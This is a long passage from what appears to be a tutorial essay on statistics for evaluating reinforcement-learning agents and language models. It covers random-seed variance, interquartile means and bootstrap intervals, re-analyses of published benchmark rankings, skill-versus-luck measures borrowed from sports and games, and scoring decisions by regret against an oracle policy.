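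### Identical algorithms that test as different

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents with the algorithm TRPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, varying only the random seed. They then split the agents into two groups of five and compared the groups' learning curves. A t-test gave p = 0.0016, so a difference this large should appear about once in 600 comparisons of an algorithm with itself. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that a test can find a false difference between identical algorithms, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Still, studies at the time normally used five seeds or fewer.

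The study also found large differences between implementations of the same algorithm, which running more seeds would not fix. On HalfCheetah, three public implementations of TRPO with the same network size averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points, so a paper could appear to beat TRPO by comparing its method with the weakest implementation.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often the false alarms occur. They began with their own: two algorithms with five seeds each, also on HalfCheetah, differed with p = 0.031, and both were the same copy of an algorithm called DDPG. Their test was Welch's t-test, which divides the gap between the averages by its estimated standard error:

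t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂)/√(s₁²/N + s₂²/N)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across runs, and t has to be larger when there are fewer runs. The main alternative is the bootstrap, which redraws the observed runs with replacement many times and measures how much the gap varies. Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly split random subsets into two groups. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and Welch's test did so slightly more than 5% of the time. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs of a single task.

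The number of seeds needed to compare two algorithms depends on the gap between their average scores. In a pilot study by Colas and colleagues, two DDPG variants averaged 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. A one-sided Welch's test would miss a true gap of that size 51% of the time with five seeds each, and 19% of the time with ten. When they ran ten, they found a difference with p = 0.0037. These calculations can mislead because a five-run pilot often understates the standard deviation. In one of the paper's examples, an unlucky pilot leads the researcher to plan for 7 seeds when the comparison needs 17. The paper recommends 20 pilot runs, which is more than most projects can budget for the whole experiment.

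### Variation within one trained agent

Even after training ends, an agent's scores can vary widely from game to game. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari video games with ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 games. On *Breakout*, the scores of agents trained with the PPO algorithm covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, so the reported average of 209.3 ± 3.2 is a poor predictor of the score in a single game. On *Q\*bert*, the scores of agents trained with A2C formed two clusters, and few games ended with scores near the average of 2,425, which fell between them.

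Luck in the test episodes is the easier part to remove, since playing another game takes far less compute than training another agent. It is harder to know which source of luck is largest. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separated the variation in a grid-world task into the effects of the training seed, the maps used for testing and the randomness of the test episodes. The size of each effect depended on the measure. Variation in the verdict on whether an agent had learned the task at all was mostly test noise, so training more agents would have been an inefficient way to make that verdict more reliable.

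### Atari 100k and the orderings that changed

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reported the largest re-test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. The Atari 100k benchmark gives an algorithm two to three hours of play on each of 26 games, and most papers that used it reported three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five published algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game. Including a second version of DrQ and extra runs of DER, the study took 18,200 training runs and at least 2,400 days of GPU time. They could then draw small sets of runs from this pool to see what a paper with only that many runs would have reported.

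The usual summary was the median: average each game over its runs, then take the middle game. It took 50 to 100 runs to pin down. It was also biased, because the median of noisy averages differs on average from the median of the true ones. Between 5 and 100 runs, SPR's expected median moved by 0.03, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over DrQ. (A score of 0 is random play and 1 an average human.)

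The researchers also re-analyzed published runs on full-length Atari, the procedurally generated games of Procgen, and a set of robot control tasks.

| Published ordering | Benchmark | After re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| OTR above DER | Atari 100k | DER is probably better |
| CURL above DER | Atari 100k | DER is better when both use the same scoring rule |
| SUNRISE above DER | Atari 100k | The scoring rule explains much of the gap |
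| SPR above DER | Atari 100k | Holds, but 5 to 15 runs are too few to show it |
| M-IQN above Rainbow | Full Atari | Intervals overlap heavily |
| C51 above DQN | Full Atari | Intervals overlap heavily |
| UCB-DrAC above PLR | Procgen | 40–50% chance of doing better on a random game |

Only the first reversal is mainly due to luck. CURL's paper reported the best of ten evaluations during training, and SUNRISE's used the best of eight settings for each game. DER scored far higher than CURL's published result when it was evaluated by CURL's rule. Overlapping intervals are a weaker finding than a reversal because they leave the ranking uncertain. On the robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their papers claimed they beat.

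### Four tools for small numbers of runs

Few researchers can do 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend statistics that pool the runs from all tasks. Suppose there are M tasks and N runs of each, with scores rescaled to be comparable across tasks.

The **interquartile mean (IQM)** is the average of the scores that remain after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of all MN scores. When MN isn't divisible by four, a common rule is to round down the number dropped at each end.

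A stratified bootstrap gives a 95% interval for the IQM or any other statistic. It draws N runs with replacement from each task separately, then calculates the statistic from all the drawn scores. After thousands of repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form the interval. The same procedure can give an interval for the difference between two algorithms. Because the tasks stay fixed, the interval supports claims about those tasks only.

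A **performance profile** shows the share of the MN scores above each threshold τ. If one algorithm's curve is never below the other's, that algorithm is at least as good at every threshold, but the curves usually cross.

**Probability of improvement.** On each task, compare every run of X with every run of Y and count the share of pairs that X wins, with ties as half. Then average over tasks:

P(X > Y) = (1/M) × [sum over tasks of P(Xₘ > Yₘ)]

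Here is a made-up example with two algorithms, three tasks and five seeds:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 4.0, 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A quarter of 15 is 3.75, rounded down to three, so the IQM drops three scores at each end and averages the middle nine. For A, that removes 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 at the bottom and 0.7, 4.0 and 5.0 at the top. B has the higher IQM, while A has the higher mean because of two of its 15 runs.

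The other tools show why. B scores above 0.5 in 80% of its runs, compared with 40% for A, but only A ever scores above 1, so their performance profiles cross. The probability that B improves on A is 0.96 on each of the first two tasks and 0.60 on the third, for an average of 0.84.

Neither lead is secure, though. About 8% of bootstrap samples include neither of A's two high scores on task 3, and A's mean then drops to about 0.48, below B's. In about 9%, four or five of the five draws are high scores, too many for the trimming to remove them all, and A's IQM passes B's. Both 95% intervals for the difference therefore include zero, and more seeds are needed to determine which agent leads on each measure.

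The IQM also differs from the expected score, which is how skill is defined here. If 40% of A's runs discover a trick in task 3, their high scores are part of A's skill, but the IQM may discard them. An algorithm's IQM may also barely drop if a quarter of its runs collapse. The IQM is a good choice when a few extreme scores would otherwise decide the result and those extremes matter little. A user who will train once and needs the agent to work should look at the low end of the profile.

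### Whether anyone can afford enough seeds

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argue that better statistics can't fix the standard benchmark. They ran each combination of eight algorithms and 14 small classic environments about 334,000 times to measure performance nearly exactly, then simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sample sizes. With the usual equal weighting of environments, bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often when there were fewer than about 100 seeds per combination. At 100 seeds, the average interval was still 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds unless one was clearly ahead.

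Highly cited papers often use one, three or five seeds, and Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable confidence intervals would need at least 20 to 50 times more compute. This is impractical for Atari, where Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs of the full benchmark take more than 1,000 GPU days. At that rate, 100 runs would take one GPU over 50 years.

Jordan and colleagues had proposed 1,000 to 10,000 runs per task, and Agarwal and colleagues replied that a handful can be enough when the runs from many tasks are pooled. In their check on Atari 100k, stratified bootstrap intervals were about right with 10 runs per game but too narrow with three. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests were different. Agarwal and colleagues checked the interval for one algorithm at a time, using a statistic that ignores extreme scores. Jordan and colleagues used the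 mean, so that bad runs would count, and required the intervals for all eight algorithms to hold at once. Publishing a full ranking is therefore a harder problem than comparing one new method with one rival.

Faster simulators also make it practical to run more seeds. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) and *CRAX* (2026) both run the environment on the GPU to speed up experiments, which allowed *CRAX* to use 20 seeds on all eight of its tasks. With three seeds, the methods' intervals overlapped for most of training and their ranking was unclear. The paper's measure of interval width fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks but still 30% on the hardest.

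Some agents' scores differ so much that almost any choice of seeds would rank them the same way. Tanaka and Mahmood ran DQN and its successor Rainbow 100 times on five Atari games. On average over the games, Rainbow's 5th-percentile run scored 49% of the scale, while DQN's 95th-percentile run scored 28%.

Jordan and colleagues recommend less ranking and more small experiments on how an algorithm works. In one such experiment, they restarted agents in rarely visited parts of a maze and found that this improved behavior across the whole maze. Of the 144 empirical papers they surveyed from the NeurIPS 2022 conference, 91% had benchmark comparisons and 35% had experiments of this kind. I find the argument convincing for researchers, but it doesn't help a buyer who has to choose an agent.

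Some recent papers report results more carefully. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) went from three seeds to nine and reported interquartile means with bootstrap intervals, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) used the software that Agarwal and colleagues released. But these intervals can still mislead readers, because a confidence interval for the average shrinks as runs accumulate, while the spread between runs does not. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend also reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. On 21 robot control tasks, that range averaged 29% of the scale for PPO and 12% for TD-MPC, the steadiest of four algorithms.

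### Seeds when language models learn by reinforcement

Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason and use tools. In a popular method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. These runs start from a capable model, which is probably why the seed often matters less than for an agent trained from scratch. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) trained small models in 84 settings with two seeds each, and the two scores differed by 0.90 points on average. If the scores are roughly normal, the standard deviation across seeds is about 0.8 points. The difference between single runs of two methods has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a 2-point gain could easily be luck.

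Other setups are much less stable. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a model on an arithmetic puzzle with four seeds. Plain GRPO collapsed to 7.7% on two of them and reached 43–47% on the other two, so no run scored near its average of 26.4%. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents try to improve a language model, most standard deviations across training seeds were one to three points, but one on coding tests was 6.9.

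The noise also depends on what the evaluator measures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, running one fine-tuning recipe with three seeds overturned five conclusions about accuracy that the researchers had already written down. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, so conclusions about those behaviors did not depend on the seed.

Three seeds can be enough to detect a large gain. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared a new method with an existing one on three seeds and found gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. The mean gain is 3.15, with a standard error of 0.35. With only three differences, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 1.64 to 4.65, entirely above zero. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents for machine-learning work, reported gains of 20.8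 points on familiar kinds of tasks and 5.0 on unfamiliar ones, and every seed of the new method scored higher than every seed of the old one. All its runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so they don't measure any variation due to luck in fine-tuning.

Both methods in the visual reasoning study used the same three seeds, but sharing seeds is weaker than pairing two agents on the same tasks, because two algorithms soon produce different data even from the same seed. The differences between the two methods' scores in that study varied slightly more than they would have if the runs were unrelated. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), by contrast, sharing seeds seems to have removed most of the noise. The new method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, although each method's scores had a standard deviation of about half a point. Three pairs are too few to say which case is typical.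 Agarwal and colleagues found that even repeating a seed with the same algorithm gave nearly unrelated scores on Atari, because of rounding differences on the chips.

Running extra seeds sometimes supports one of a paper's claims and undermines another. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tested a variant of GRPO on competition mathematics. On the main seed, the variant raised the success rate from 7.6% to 8.6%, but on two further seeds it was slightly worse than GRPO. Its pass@256 improved on all three seeds, by 4.4, 3.4 and 2.3 points. The main seed was the most favorable to the variant on both measures. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained three search agents with five seeds each. The new agent beat one baseline on every seed and tied with the other.

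Benchmark studies use few seeds because each run takes so much compute. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports 188 to 321 hours on H100 chips for each seed of a coding agent, and used three seeds for its main results but one for several side experiments. *AgriManager* (2026), a test of farm-management agents, replaced the single runs in its submitted version with three seeds for each of 30 configurations, which took 1,054 GPU-hours.

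### How many claimed gains held up

The developers of the methods ran most of the tests above. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested other people's models on six sets of mathematics problems, using the same software for every model and tuning the settings for each one. They ran the three smallest sets ten times and the others three times. AIME 2024, one of the six sets, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

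Ten of the models were made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers. Two of the ten were trained to give shorter answers rather than more accurate ones. Of the other eight, only DeepScaleR showed a clear gain across the benchmarks. Two had modest gains that mostly did not carry over to the next year's AIME problems, and five had no significant gain. Those five included the three Open-RS models, although their developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on some tests.

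Reinforcement learning did better on models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. All seven of these models improved, most clearly on the larger problem sets. But only one, Open Reasoner Zero, generally beat the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model.

These repeats measured only the variation from testing. Each model came from a single training run, so the study shows which released models are better but can't establish which training recipes are. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024, and the study doesn't show how much of that gain a second training run would reproduce.

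## Estimating how much of a ranking's spread is skill

A standard error shows how far luck can move one agent's score, but not how much of the spread between agents in a ranking reflects skill. Sports analysts estimate the share due to skill in league tables with a short calculation. *Some Sports Have All the Luck* credits the baseball analyst Tom Tango with tackling the problem first and Michael Mauboussin with bringing it more attention.

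If a team's luck is unrelated to its skill, the variances add up:

observed variance = skill variance + luck variance

The observed variance comes directly from the table. The luck variance is 0.25/n, which is the variance in win rate for a team with an even chance of winning each of n games. Subtracting the luck variance from the observed variance gives the skill variance.

Take a league in which every team plays 16 games and the win rates have a standard deviation of 0.19. The luck standard deviation is √(0.25/16) = 0.125, so

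skill variance = 0.19² − 0.125² = 0.0361 − 0.0156 = 0.0205

Dividing this by the observed variance gives the score reliability, 0.0205/0.0361, or about 0.57. *Luck is Hard to Beat* (Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo, 2017) develops a coefficient of this kind and applies it to 198 leagues in 84 countries. A value near zero means the league table looks like the result of coin tosses. A negative value means the teams finished closer together than they normally would by luck alone.

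The 0.57 is slightly too low, because uneven games involve less luck than even ones. Multiplying the skill variance by n/(n − 1) corrects for this and gives a reliability of 0.60. The schedule can cause a larger error. Gilbert and Wells (2018) point out in *Ludometrics* that a team's win rate also depends on which opponents it happened to face, and the calculation counts an easy schedule as skill.

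### Shrinking a score toward the average

Suppose a team in this league wins 12 of its 16 games, a rate of 0.75. Teams near the top of a table have usually had some good luck, so 0.75 is probably too high an estimate of its skill. The best straight-line prediction of skill from observed scores has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the observed variance. Since luck is unrelated to skill, the covariance is just the skill variance, and the slope is the score reliability:

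estimated skill = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

For this team, that is 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.64. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) uses the same reasoning to show that the correlation between talent and results is the square root of the reliability, here 0.75.

Shrinkage has the same effect as adding about 12 imaginary games to each team's record and counting half of them as wins. The number of games is 0.25 divided by the skill variance. It is also how many games a season needs for skill and luck to contribute equally to the spread in records. After 82 games, the reliability would be 0.87.

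Now suppose ten agents attempt the same tasks. Their scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and luck alone would produce 1.0. The skill variance is 1.21 − 1.00 = 0.21, and the score reliability is 0.21/1.21, or about 0.17. An agent that leads the average by 1.5 points therefore has an estimated true lead of 0.26 points. If skill and luck are both roughly normal, the standard deviation around that estimate is 0.42 points, and the agent has about a 27% chance of being below average in skill.

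Shrinkage changes the gaps between agents but not their order if luck adds the same variance to every agent's score. If some agents had fewer runs, the order can change too. Suppose agent A scores 1.5 points above average with a luck standard deviation of 1.5, and agent B scores 1.2 points above average with a luck standard deviation of 0.7. With the same skill variance of 0.21, A's estimated lead over the average shrinks to 0.13 and B's to 0.36, so B moves ahead.

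The reliability estimate is rough when there are few agents. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks with AI judges, notes that the estimate of skill variance has one fewer degree of freedom than there are systems, however many items the benchmark has. With ten agents and a known luck variance, the 95% interval for the reliability runs from 0 to 0.75. Ten equally good agents would produce a spread of at least 1.1 points about 28% of the time, so this table is weak evidence that the agents differ at all. Even with a league of 32 teams, the interval is 0.33 to 0.76.

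### Luck that all the agents share

Unlike the ordinary standard error of one agent's score, the luck standard deviation of 1.0 excludes task difficulty that all the agents share, because that difficulty doesn't affect the spread between them. The luck variance of a ranking should include only the error that can change the order, which *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI raters, calls "relative error". "Absolute error" also includes anything that moves all the scores together.

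Paired differences isolate the luck that differs between agents. If this luck has variance L for each agent, the luck in the difference between two agents has variance 2L. To estimate L, the evaluator calculates the squared standard error of the paired difference for every pair of agents (45 pairs for ten agents), averages these values and halves the result.

In the earlier 500-task example, with three runs per task, the standard error is 1.39 points for one agent's score and 1.38 for the paired difference between two agents. The luck standard deviation for a ranking is 1.38/√2 = 0.97, close to the 1.0 assumed above. An evaluator who used 1.39 instead would subtract its square, 1.93, from an observed variance of 1.21 and get a negative skill variance. Shared task difficulty cancels out of the paired difference only if every agent attempts the same tasks, and on many leaderboards some agents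 skip some of them.

If only those 500 tasks matter, an agent's strengths on them count as skill. The luck standard deviation then falls to 0.87, and the table's reliability rises to about 0.38.

The paired calculation works even with one run per task, but as *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out, a single-run test cannot separate run noise from an agent's real strengths on particular tasks. The paper also gives 1.96 × √(2L) as the smallest observed gap that counts as a detectable difference between two systems. For the ten agents, that is 2.8 points, so an agent 1.5 points above the average is not clearly ahead of one 1.2 points below it.

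### Split-half agreement

An evaluator can also estimate score reliability without calculating the luck variance. Divide the tasks at random into two halves, score every agent on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. A half-length test contains more luck than the full one, so the correlation r is too low. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for the length:

reliability of the full test = 2r/(1 + r)

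In the 16-game league, win rates from two sets of eight games would correlate at about 0.40, and the formula gives 0.80/1.40 = 0.57, as before.

The method needs many competitors. For the ten agents, the expected correlation is about 0.10, but a correlation calculated from ten pairs of scores has a standard error of about 0.33. Averaging over many random splits removes the luck of any one split, but not the error that comes from having only ten agents.

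Anything that stays the same in both halves also counts as skill. If the halves are two runs of the same tasks, the correlation includes each agent's luck in which tasks came up. If every run uses one prompt, it includes any advantage the prompt gives certain agents.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between groups of measurements rather than within them. If each group contains the repeated scores of one agent, the ICC is the score reliability of a single measurement. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, who wrote *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, grouped the results by task instead and calculated a separate ICC for each agent:

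ICC = between-task variance/(between-task variance + within-task variance)

A high ICC means that the agent passes and fails mostly the same tasks on every run. It doesn't measure how well the benchmark separates agents. Ten identical agents could each have an ICC of 0.9, and the score reliability of their ranking would still be zero.

The researchers tested agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. Most agents attempted each question 64 times. On GAIA, the ICC ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. The reported range on FRAMES was 0.4955 to 0.7118, although the detailed results include 0.735 for GPT-4o with web search.

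The ICC settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks and after 32 or more on complex reasoning. Much of the change as runs were added comes from the formula. The researchers estimated between-task variance from the raw variance of the task averages, which also includes the within-task variance divided by the number of runs. For GPT-5 on the easiest GAIA level, this bias alone would produce an ICC of about 0.80 with two runs and 0.77 with 64, and the reported values are 0.797 and 0.774. Subtracting the extra term, as in the earlier section on repeated runs, removes the bias for any number of runs from two up. The recommended run counts are therefore not a general minimum, though estimates from very few runs are still noisy.

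The paper also argues that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too, but this doesn't follow. On the hardest GAIA level, GPT-5 solved 44.2% of the questions and GPT-4o solved 6.6%, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. GPT-5's ICC was about twice as high, but so was its within-task variance (0.094 against 0.044). Its ICC was higher because it could solve some of the questions and not others, while GPT-4o failed nearly all of them.

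### Measuring skill and chance in games

Some courts treat a game as gambling if luck matters more than skill, so researchers have tried to measure how much each contributes. Their methods differ mainly in what they compare.

The simplest approach is to pick the skilled players in advance and see whether they win. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, did this for the 57 tournaments of the 2010 World Series of Poker, using published rankings and earlier results to label 720 of the 32,496 entrants as highly skilled. Those players earned an average return of 30.5% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost an average of 15.6%. Because they were labeled beforehand, lucky results in 2010 can't have put anyone in the skilled group.

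The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. A few huge prizes strongly affect the returns, which were 9.8% for skilled players and −13.8% for the others when the final Main Event was excluded. The study covers a single year, and one of its six skilled subgroups, past tournament winners, lost 14.3%. When Levitt and Miles compared skilled and other players in pairs, the skilled player finished higher 54.9% of the time. Baseball teams that had made the previous year's playoffs won a similar share of games, 55.7%, against teams that had missed them. But a poker tournament usually lasts days, so the comparison doesn't show that a hand of poker involves as much skill as a baseball game. Methods that remove the luck of the deal can detect skill in far fewer hands.

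Another approach is to check whether results persist. Getty, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Luck and the Law*, studied fantasy sports on the site FanDuel, where players assemble imaginary teams of real athletes and score points from the athletes' performances. They compared each player's win rate in the first half of a season (P) with the rate in the second half (Q). Their measure is

R* = 1 − B/A

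where A is the variance of (P + Q − 1)/√2 and B is the variance of (Q − P)/√2, with more weight on players who played more games. Lasting skill raises A but not B. R* is 0 on average for pure luck and approaches 1 for pure skill. If everyone plays the same number of games, it equals the score reliability of the full season.

R* therefore rises with the number of games. It passed 0.5 among players with at least about 5 games of fantasy basketball, 20 of baseball, 25 of football or 40 of hockey. Getty and colleagues had to drop each player's last five games because people tend to quit after a losing streak. Their method rated professional football as mostly skill despite its 16-game season, and they could not explain why. FanDuel partly funded the work but had no editorial control.

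In *Skat and Poker* (2020), Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler used more than four million online games to measure how widely players' Elo ratings spread. The standard deviation was over 170 points for chess but no more than 30 for poker and the card game skat. To estimate the spread for a game that is half luck, the researchers replaced every other chess result with a coin toss, which reduced the standard deviation to 45. Because poker and skat both fall below that threshold, they concluded that both games are more than half luck. Even so, a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent has about a 75% chance of being ahead after 100 games. A weakness of this method is that the threshold depends on who was playing chess, and more evenly matched players would have produced a lower one.

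Gilbert and Wells estimated the luck in a single match. In their model, each player's performance is skill plus a random fluctuation with variance 1, and the better performance wins. If σ² is the variance of skill among the players, the share of luck is 1/(1 + σ²).

| Game | Estimated share of luck in one match |
|---|---|
| Go (professionals) | 0.59 |
| Chess (top players) | 0.64 |
| American football (NFL) | 0.62–0.75 |
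| Basketball (NBA) | 0.68–0.76 |
| *Seasons* (card game) | 0.82 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 0.86–0.88 |
| Baseball (MLB) | 0.90 |
| *Race for the Galaxy* (card game) | 0.998 |

The ranges cover two or three seasons. American football has the least luck per match of the four team sports, but Mauboussin's method places it among the sports where luck affects season results more, because its teams play so few games. Both results can be correct because they describe luck over different lengths of play.

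The model assumes that skill stays constant, so it counts any improvement as luck. The percentages also depend on how luck is defined. Gilbert and Wells propose a second measure, based on how much knowing who is playing reduces uncertainty about the result. It put luck at 91% for the 2015 football season, while the first measure gave 65% with the same fitted model.

In *Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking*, Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues (2024) measured how much players improve with experience. Chess ranked highest and the card game teen patti lowest, with rummy and ludo in between. This approach suits games that people learn by playing, but an AI agent with fixed weights and no memory between games would show no improvement, however well it played.

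### When the competitors are nearly equal

Mauboussin's "paradox of skill" is that luck accounts for more of the variation in results as competitors become more evenly matched, even if all of them are excellent. In the 16-game league, suppose better coaching improves every team and halves the standard deviation of skill, from 0.143 to about 0.072. The luck variance hardly changes, so the score reliability drops from 0.57 to 0.25. The season would need 64 games to bring the reliability back to 0.57.

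Any measure of this kind therefore describes a game as played by a certain population, not the game by itself. *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of poker* (Lambrecht, 2020) gives an example in which the rules stay the same. In fast two-player tournaments of Texas hold'em, the standard deviation of the ratings was 5.4 points when entry cost $3.50 and 4.8 when it cost $60, so the $60 tournaments would look like a game of slightly more luck. Lambrecht suggests that players at the higher stakes may be more experienced and closer to optimal play.

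Gilbert and Wells accept that luck depends on the population of players and build this dependence into their definition. This is reasonable for predicting who will win but limits comparisons between games. For instance, their finding that Go has less luck than chess holds only if the two groups of players represent a similar range of ability.

The same limit applies to benchmarks, and it can make a ranking look much more reliable than it is. Adding an eleventh agent that scores 20 points below the average of the ten raises the observed variance from 1.21 to about 37 and the score reliability from 0.17 to 0.97, even though the evidence about the original ten hasn't changed. Shrinking scores toward the new average would also be a mistake, because the weak agent plainly doesn't belong to the same group.

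A leaderboard that includes old and small models can therefore have high overall reliability and still give little information about the order of the top models. Hardy and colleagues recommend re-estimating reliability whenever the competitors change. In their combined ranking of models from nine benchmarks, the probability that a model is better than the one ranked next to it was often close to one half.

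For near-equal frontier agents, the evaluator should calculate reliability within the group whose order matters. That group should be chosen by something other than the scores under test, such as release dates or an older benchmark, because picking the ten highest scores narrows the observed spread and favors agents that had good luck. It also helps to publish the luck standard deviation alongside the reliability, because a luck standard deviation of 1.0 point remains useful when weaker agents join the table, unlike a reliability of 0.17.

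A low reliability among such agents means that the benchmark can't order them at its present size. It doesn't imply that the agents lack skill or that the benchmark is bad. Raising the reliability of the ten-agent table to 0.5 would take about 2,400 tasks instead of 500, and raising it to 0.8 would take 19 times the current number. Tasks on which the agents differ more would also help, since they increase the skill variance.

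More tasks reduce only some kinds of luck. To rank models rather than complete agents, Hardy and colleagues use

reliability = M/(M + T/n + F/a + R/(na))

where M is the variance of skill between models, T is the variance in how well particular models suit particular tasks, F is the variance in how well they suit particular scaffolds, and R is the remaining variation. The test has n tasks and a scaffolds. Increasing n does nothing to F/a. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, an unlimited number of tasks would raise the estimated reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

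Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's advantage on any one benchmark counts for less. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost about $8,100, while running all nine in full would cost more than $47,000. These savings apply to ranking the whole range of models on the leaderboard, but ordering only the best few would take more tasks.

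## Scoring decisions by regret against an oracle policy

Adding tasks makes a ranking more reliable, but slowly. An evaluator who can work out the best decision in each situation can improve reliability faster by scoring decisions instead of outcomes. The evaluator compares the agent's decisions with those of an oracle policy, which plays optimally given a stated amount of information. The agent's regret is how much less expected value its choices yield than the oracle policy's.

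### The return identity

Two functions describe optimal play. V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s if every later decision is optimal. Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and playing optimally after that. If the action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, then

Q*(s, a) = average of [r + V*(s′)]

and V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) among the available actions. The change in an agent's prospects over one step is r + V*(s′) − V*(s). Adding and subtracting Q*(s, a) splits it into two terms:

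[r + V*(s′) − Q*(s, a)] + [Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]

When the steps of a run are added up, each V*(s′) cancels against the V*(s) of the next step. The value at the end is zero, so only the start remains:

return − V*(start) = sum of chance terms + sum of decision terms

The return is the total reward in the run. The first bracket is the chance term, which averages zero because Q* is by definition the average of r + V*(s′). The second is the decision term. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so the decision terms add up to minus the regret. Averaging over runs gives

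skill = V*(start) − expected regret

Regret therefore ranks agents with the same starting point exactly as their expected scores would, but without the noise of the chance terms.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives an identity of the same form that uses the agent's own average results in place of V*. This version helps in training, but it can't rank agents, because each agent's decision terms then average zero.

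*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) illustrates these terms with a puzzle. A dance needs a golden dragon head, which went onto the troupe's van on Saturday with probability 0.3. The agent can travel back in time and load the head itself, but it can't change anything it has already seen in a record. It can guarantee success by ignoring a photo taken after the van left. If it looks, there is a 70% chance that it sees the head was left behind, in which case it must fail.

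Looking at the photo lowers the value from 1 to 0.3, so the decision's regret is 0.7. If the photo shows an empty stand, the agent succeeds, and the identity becomes 1 − 1 = 0.7 − 0.7. Otherwise the agent fails, and the identity becomes 0 − 1 = −0.3 − 0.7. The regret is 0.7 either way, and the chance terms average 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

### Two arms and 100 pulls

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between "arms" that give random rewards. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. Over 100 pulls, V*(start) is 60, and each pull of the worse arm has a regret of 0.1.

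An agent that splits its pulls evenly has a regret of 5, and one that always picks the better arm has a regret of 0. Their winnings average 55 and 60, each with a standard deviation of about 5. If they play separately, the splitter earns more about 21% of the time and ties another 4%. If the splitter wins 58 and the other agent wins 55, the identity gives 58 − 60 = 3 − 5 for the splitter and 55 − 60 = −5 − 0 for the other, where the first term on the right is luck and the second is regret. Regret ranks these two agents correctly every time because it depends only on which arms they pulled.

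### What the oracle knows

Regret depends on how much the oracle knows. Suppose nobody has told the agent which of the two arms is better. Three different oracles then put three different values on the first pull:

| The oracle knows | Value of the first pull |
|---|---|
| Only what the agent could know | 0.55 |
| The true probabilities of both arms | 0.60 |
| Which arms will pay on this pull | 0.80 |

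The first oracle is the fair comparison for judging decisions. The identity still holds if the "state" is defined as everything the agent has observed so far. Regret against the second oracle also includes losses from lacking information the agent had no way to get, so even the best possible learner has some regret.

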